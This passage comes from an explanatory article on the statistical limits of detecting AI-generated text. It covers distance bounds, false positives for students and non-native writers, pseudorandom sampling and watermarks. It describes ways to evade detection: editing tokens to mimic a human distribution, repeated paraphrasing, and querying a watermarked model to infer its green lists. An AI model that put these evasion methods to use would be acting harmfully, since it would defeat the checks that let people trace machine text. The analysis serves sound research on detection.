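Mixing whole human posts into a bot's output also increases the number of samples detection needs, but doesn't prevent detection. If half the posts are human and come from the same distribution H, the distance per post falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The number of samples needed then rises from 22 to 45 in the table's top row, and from 320 to about 1,300 in the bottom row.

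Editing within a text can hinder detection more. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) studies text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. An editor overrides the model at each position with some probability and may choose the replacements in any way. Suppose that some human writer, in every context, uses each possible next token at least 80% as often as the model does. An editor who overrides 20% of the tokens can then give the edited text the same distribution as that writer's, so no length of text is enough to tell them apart. If the editor overrides too few tokens to match any human writer under consideration, some detector has two error rates that both tend to 0 as the text grows.

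An editor would need to know both distributions to achieve this, so the result describes the worst case. Li and colleagues also found that existing detectors resist ordinary edits better if they limit how strongly any one token can count as evidence of human writing. They tested this limit on Binoculars, a detector that compares how two related models predict a text. When they replaced 20% of the machine text with human passages at random places, the limit raised Binoculars' detection rate by 27 percentage points at a 5% FPR.

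### When longer text helps

Schnell points out that the two Maryland theorems are compatible. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same ceiling as Sadasivan and colleagues, with tₙ in place of t. Sadasivan and colleagues let t fall while the amount of text stays fixed, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues fix t and let the amount of text grow. If models improve and investigators also collect more text, whether detection gets harder depends on which changes faster. At worst, offsetting each halving of t takes four times as many samples.

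Schnell adds that a longer document makes detection easier only if its later passages contain differences that the earlier ones did not already reveal. The best detector cannot do worse on a longer text, because the longer text includes the shorter one, but its error rate need not approach zero. Suppose human and machine essays differ only in that 60% of machine essays and 50% of human ones are formal in tone, and each essay keeps its tone throughout. The first sentence then reveals the tone and the rest adds no evidence, so t is 0.1 for an essay of any length.

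The idea that such differences accumulate predates the Maryland dispute. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treated detection as a test on n tokens. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts that the best detector misses falls roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the per-token KL divergence from H to M. This formula contains both sides of the later dispute: a model that predicts human text better has a smaller D and is harder to detect, but a longer text can offset this.

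Detection can succeed even when D is small if the text is long enough. At 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality gave no useful bound for a 300-token passage. But after 3,000 tokens the exponent nD is 30, and a detector that knew both distributions would almost never miss. The formula assumes either independent tokens, which Varshney and colleagues regard as the easier case, or a source whose statistics stay stable over a long text.

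Later work drops some of these assumptions. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai prove that as a text from a language model gets longer, the average surprise per token approaches the average uncertainty of the model's predictions, even if the model's statistics change within the text. A detector can test for this, but the test identifies machine text only if human text fails it. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) sets its detection threshold with a version of the central limit theorem that allows each token to depend on those before it.

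Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) say in *Position*, the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML, that either more samples or longer sequences can provide the evidence needed for detection. The theorems support using more samples more firmly than using longer sequences, because separate posts are closer to independent than the sentences of one essay.

Measurements on real detectors show how much length can matter. Janga and Zhan tested three detectors that need no training. They used news, Wikipedia text and product reviews, with machine text from two small open-weight models. At a 5% FPR, Binoculars caught 10.5% of 10-token machine passages and 59.1% of 200-token ones. A detector that uses only the probability of each token caught 3.7% and 36.3%, and the researchers estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. The right threshold also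 depends on length. The one chosen for Binoculars at 200 tokens wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages.

Some detectors can work with texts shorter than these lengths. Pangram's results on very short Amazon reviews show that a short text can contain far more evidence than these simpler scores extract.

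## Which writers and which machine outputs are compared

The theorem limits detection for a given H and a given M, and part of the dispute is about which H and M to use. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) argued that the impossibility result treats human writing as one "monolithic" distribution, although people such as Donald Trump and Barack Obama express themselves very differently. They also argued that the way programs sample words keeps t close to 1 however good the model is.

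### One writer or many

Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any pair of distributions. H can be one politician's speeches and M the output of a model imitating that politician, or H can be a weighted mixture of many writers and M a mixture of models imitating them.

This reply successfully defends the theorem, because the proof works for any H, but it doesn't settle which human and machine writing to compare in practice. A teacher who has a student's earlier essays can compare the machine's writing with that student's, but one who has only a single essay must compare the machine's writing with that of everyone who might have handed it in.

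The two comparisons can give very different distances. The model in the four-text world writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a class of ten, one student might write only A, two only B, three only C and four only D. An essay from a randomly chosen student has exactly the model's distribution, so t for the class is 0 and a detector that doesn't know the author can only guess. But each student's own distance from the model is at least 0.6. A teacher who knows that a particular student writes only D can flag A, B and C, which catches 60% of machine texts with no false positives.

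### When the student's style is unknown

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, N. A. Garland considers a teacher who has only one essay. The hypothesis "a student wrote this" is a composite null hypothesis, meaning that it covers many distributions, because any of many students could be the writer. Each student has a separate false positive rate, so a detector with a low average rate can still have a very high one for a few students.

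Garland applies the inequality TPR − FPR ≤ t to one student at a time. Suppose 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the model, and a detector catches 80% of machine text. For each of those students, the FPR is at least 80% − 5% = 75%. Even if the detector never flags anyone else, its average FPR is at least 10% of 75%, or 7.5%. If 10,000 honest students each hand in one essay, the detector makes about 750 false accusations.

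Limiting the FPR for every student is more restrictive than limiting the average. If no student can have an FPR above 1% and the closest student is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine text. A 1% limit on the average FPR would allow up to 15% in the same example, because the students closest to the model could have an FPR of 10% while everyone else had an FPR of zero.

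Garland calls these inputs illustrative and notes that nobody has measured them, but also argues that they are plausible. That argument has several weaknesses.

One is the distance between human and machine text, which the paper says Sadasivan and colleagues estimated at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for 300-token passages from GPT-3 models. They actually used passages of 25 to 100 tokens, and the true distance cannot fall as passages get longer. They also used a trained classifier, which underestimates the distance if it misses differences. The true distance at 300 tokens could therefore be well above 0.4. These models are also far older than the assistants for which detector tests now give a t of about 0.97 or more.

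The paper then treats the pooled distance, between the model and all students, as an upper limit on each student's distance from the model in the overlapping group. This is wrong, because in the class of ten the pooled distance is 0 and the individual distances are 0.6 or more. For any set of texts, the pooled difference from the model is the average of the students' differences, and positive and negative differences can cancel. The pooled distance is therefore at most the average of the individual distances, as the paper's own appendix states. Some students may still write very much like the model, but a small pooled distance doesn't show that they do.

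The paper also suggests that 5% to 20% of students at diverse universities write close to the model, partly because early detectors flagged so many essays by non-native speakers. But a bad detector can do that when the distance is large. A good detector, on the other hand, can limit the share of such students. Rearranging Garland's inequality gives

share of writers within δ of the model ≤ average FPR / (TPR − δ).

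In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram flagged 97% of fully AI-written documents and none of the 9,687 human ones, so its true FPR is plausibly below about 0.03%. Writers within δ = 0.05 of the machine text can therefore account for at most about 0.03% of the human collection, far below the 10% in the example. But those documents are not a sample of student essays, so a university would have to repeat the calculation on its own students' work.

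Garland also shows that a group's average FPR is at least the detector's TPR minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and the model's. This is the original inequality with H set to the group's writing. Using it to predict false positives requires an upper limit on the distance, but a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit. Garland therefore recommends that universities measure the FPR directly, on confirmed human essays from each group and for each type of assignment. A 500-word summary of an assigned article, for instance, probably leaves less room for individual style than a personal reflection.

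### False positives among non-native writers

The best-known measurements of this kind come from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was about 61% for the TOEFL essays and about 5% for the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors.

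Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the others, meaning that a language model found their wording easier to predict. Liang and colleagues suggest that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and constructions, which some detectors mistake for a sign of machine writing. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12%, even though AI had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%, but some of those flags may have been correct because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays.

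The 2023 study used small samples, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. Schnell contrasts it with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. They reported near-perfect separation of human and ChatGPT essays and found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers, so t must have been close to 1 for those essays. GRE candidates may write better English than TOEFL candidates, but the contrast suggests that many of the false positives in the 2023 study came from poor detectors rather than unavoidable overlap.

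According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin responded to the 2023 study with its own analysis. Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

A much larger test, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), found very large differences between detectors. It ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. The table gives results for five of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

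| Detector | FPR before editing | FPR after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank, based on how highly a model ranks each word | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The test included no native writers, so it cannot show that any detector is biased against non-native writers. A similar RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of the human passages that Jabarian and Imas collected, which suggests that its errors are not limited to non-native writers. The 0.0% for Binoculars does not put a lower limit on t, because there is no TPR to compare it with.

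The effect of editing bears more directly on the choice of H, because the distribution of even one person's writing depends on who edits it. With the author and content unchanged, editing lowered MAGE's FPR and raised Fast-DetectGPT's. The sizes of these changes differ somewhat in another of the paper's tables, but the directions are the same.

### What a flag shows about one essay

The probability that a flagged student used AI depends on the FPR for writers like that student and on how common AI use is. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

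odds after the flag = odds before the flag × TPR / FPR.

In Schnell's example of 10,000 essays, the ratio TPR/FPR is 95%/5%, or 19, so a flag raises the odds that an essay is AI-generated from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%. If half of the essays were AI-generated, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

If the student belongs to a group with an FPR of 61%, the ratio is only about 1.6, and a flag raises the probability of AI use from 1% to about 1.5%, or from 50% to 61%. With an FPR of 0.03% and a TPR of 97%, the ratio exceeds 3,000, and a flag raises the probability from 1% to about 97%. An FPR averaged over everyone can hide such differences between groups.

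A score such as "98% AI-generated" may not be a probability of this kind. Schnell points out that it may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-written. Even a well-calibrated probability depends on an assumed frequency of AI use, which may differ from the actual frequency in the class being checked.

### Pseudorandom output

Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that a model using a pseudorandom number generator can produce only a small share of the possible texts. With a 64-bit seed and a fixed prompt, it can write at most 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, different texts. True randomness with only two plausible options for each of 300 tokens would allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The texts the model can produce have a total probability of 1 under the real machine distribution and almost 0 under H, so t is almost 1.

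To exploit this, a detector must recognise the reachable texts. It could run the model with every seed and look for a match, which would take about a million runs for a 20-bit seed but is impractical for a long one. Cryptographers design generators so that, as far as anyone knows, no shortcut exists. If none exists, a polynomial-time program can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness only by a negligible margin, ε.

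Sadasivan and colleagues call the distance that counts only polynomial-time tests the computational total variation distance. It is never larger than the ordinary total variation distance, which counts all tests, including slower ones.

Let M be the distribution the model would have with true randomness, and M′ the one it has with the generator. For any efficient test, the difference between H and M′ is at most the difference between H and M plus the difference between M and M′. The difference between H and M is at most t. The difference between M and M′ is at most ε, because a test that did better would also expose the generator. The computational distance between H and M′ is thus at most t + ε, and the geometry of the original proof gives

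AUROC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2 + ε.

As the seed gets longer, ε shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the number of bits.

The proof doesn't cover a greedy sampler, another example that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. A greedy sampler always picks the most likely token, so it produces only one text for each prompt. Someone who knows the model and the prompt can detect that text in polynomial time by running the model again and comparing the results. But a detector rarely has both the model and the prompt, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues accept that detection without access to the model remains hard, because nobody has fully characterised how the model's text differs from human text.

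Sadasivan and colleagues instead answer such examples by noting that most public models are not designed to avoid detection, and that a person who wants to avoid it can use a tool built for that. Their forecast is about the M that such a person would choose, so the high values of t that detectors find for ordinary prompts don't refute it. Those values do show, however, that ordinary use of better models has not made detection fail.

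### Watermarks and rewritten text

A watermark uses pseudorandom numbers to make detection easier. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, a secret rule selects a "green list" of tokens based on the preceding tokens. In their main setting, the list contains a quarter of the vocabulary. The model raises the scores of the green tokens before it samples the next token. A detector that has the rule can reconstruct each list and count the green tokens in the text.

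In 200 tokens of human text, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 6. If half the tokens in watermarked text are green, a detector that flags texts with at least 75 green tokens makes almost no errors, and t is above 0.999 (treating the tokens as independent). The computational distance is equally high for a detector with the key, because counting green tokens is fast. The developer chooses the key and keeps it, whereas the user can change a sampling seed at random.

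A watermark also largely avoids the need to know how a particular student writes. The key doesn't depend on the writer, so about a quarter of an honest writer's tokens should be green regardless of style or native language. The developer can therefore set a threshold that gives nearly every writer the same low FPR. Exceptions can include very repetitive text and text by someone who deliberately imitates the watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and inferred enough about its green lists to help a person write a passage that the detector flagged.

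Rewriting weakens the watermark. For a given machine-written passage, let H be the distribution of human rewordings and M the distribution of a paraphrasing program's rewordings. The inequality from the theorem's proof then becomes

share of the program's rewordings flagged ≤ share of human rewordings flagged + t.

If the program rewords the passage much as people would, any detector, including a watermark detector, must either miss many of the program's versions or flag many of the human ones.

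Flagging one of those human versions is a false positive if the writer expressed the same content independently, because the text then has no watermark. People who edit the watermarked passage usually keep some of its phrases, so a flag would correctly indicate a machine source. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to reword watermarked passages to remove the watermark. With a threshold set for an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the detector still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens on average. When GPT-3.5 or a specialised program reworded the passages, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600.

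The repeated paraphrasing that Sadasivan and colleagues used was much more damaging. They also point out that a watermark does little to prevent misuse unless all powerful models have one.
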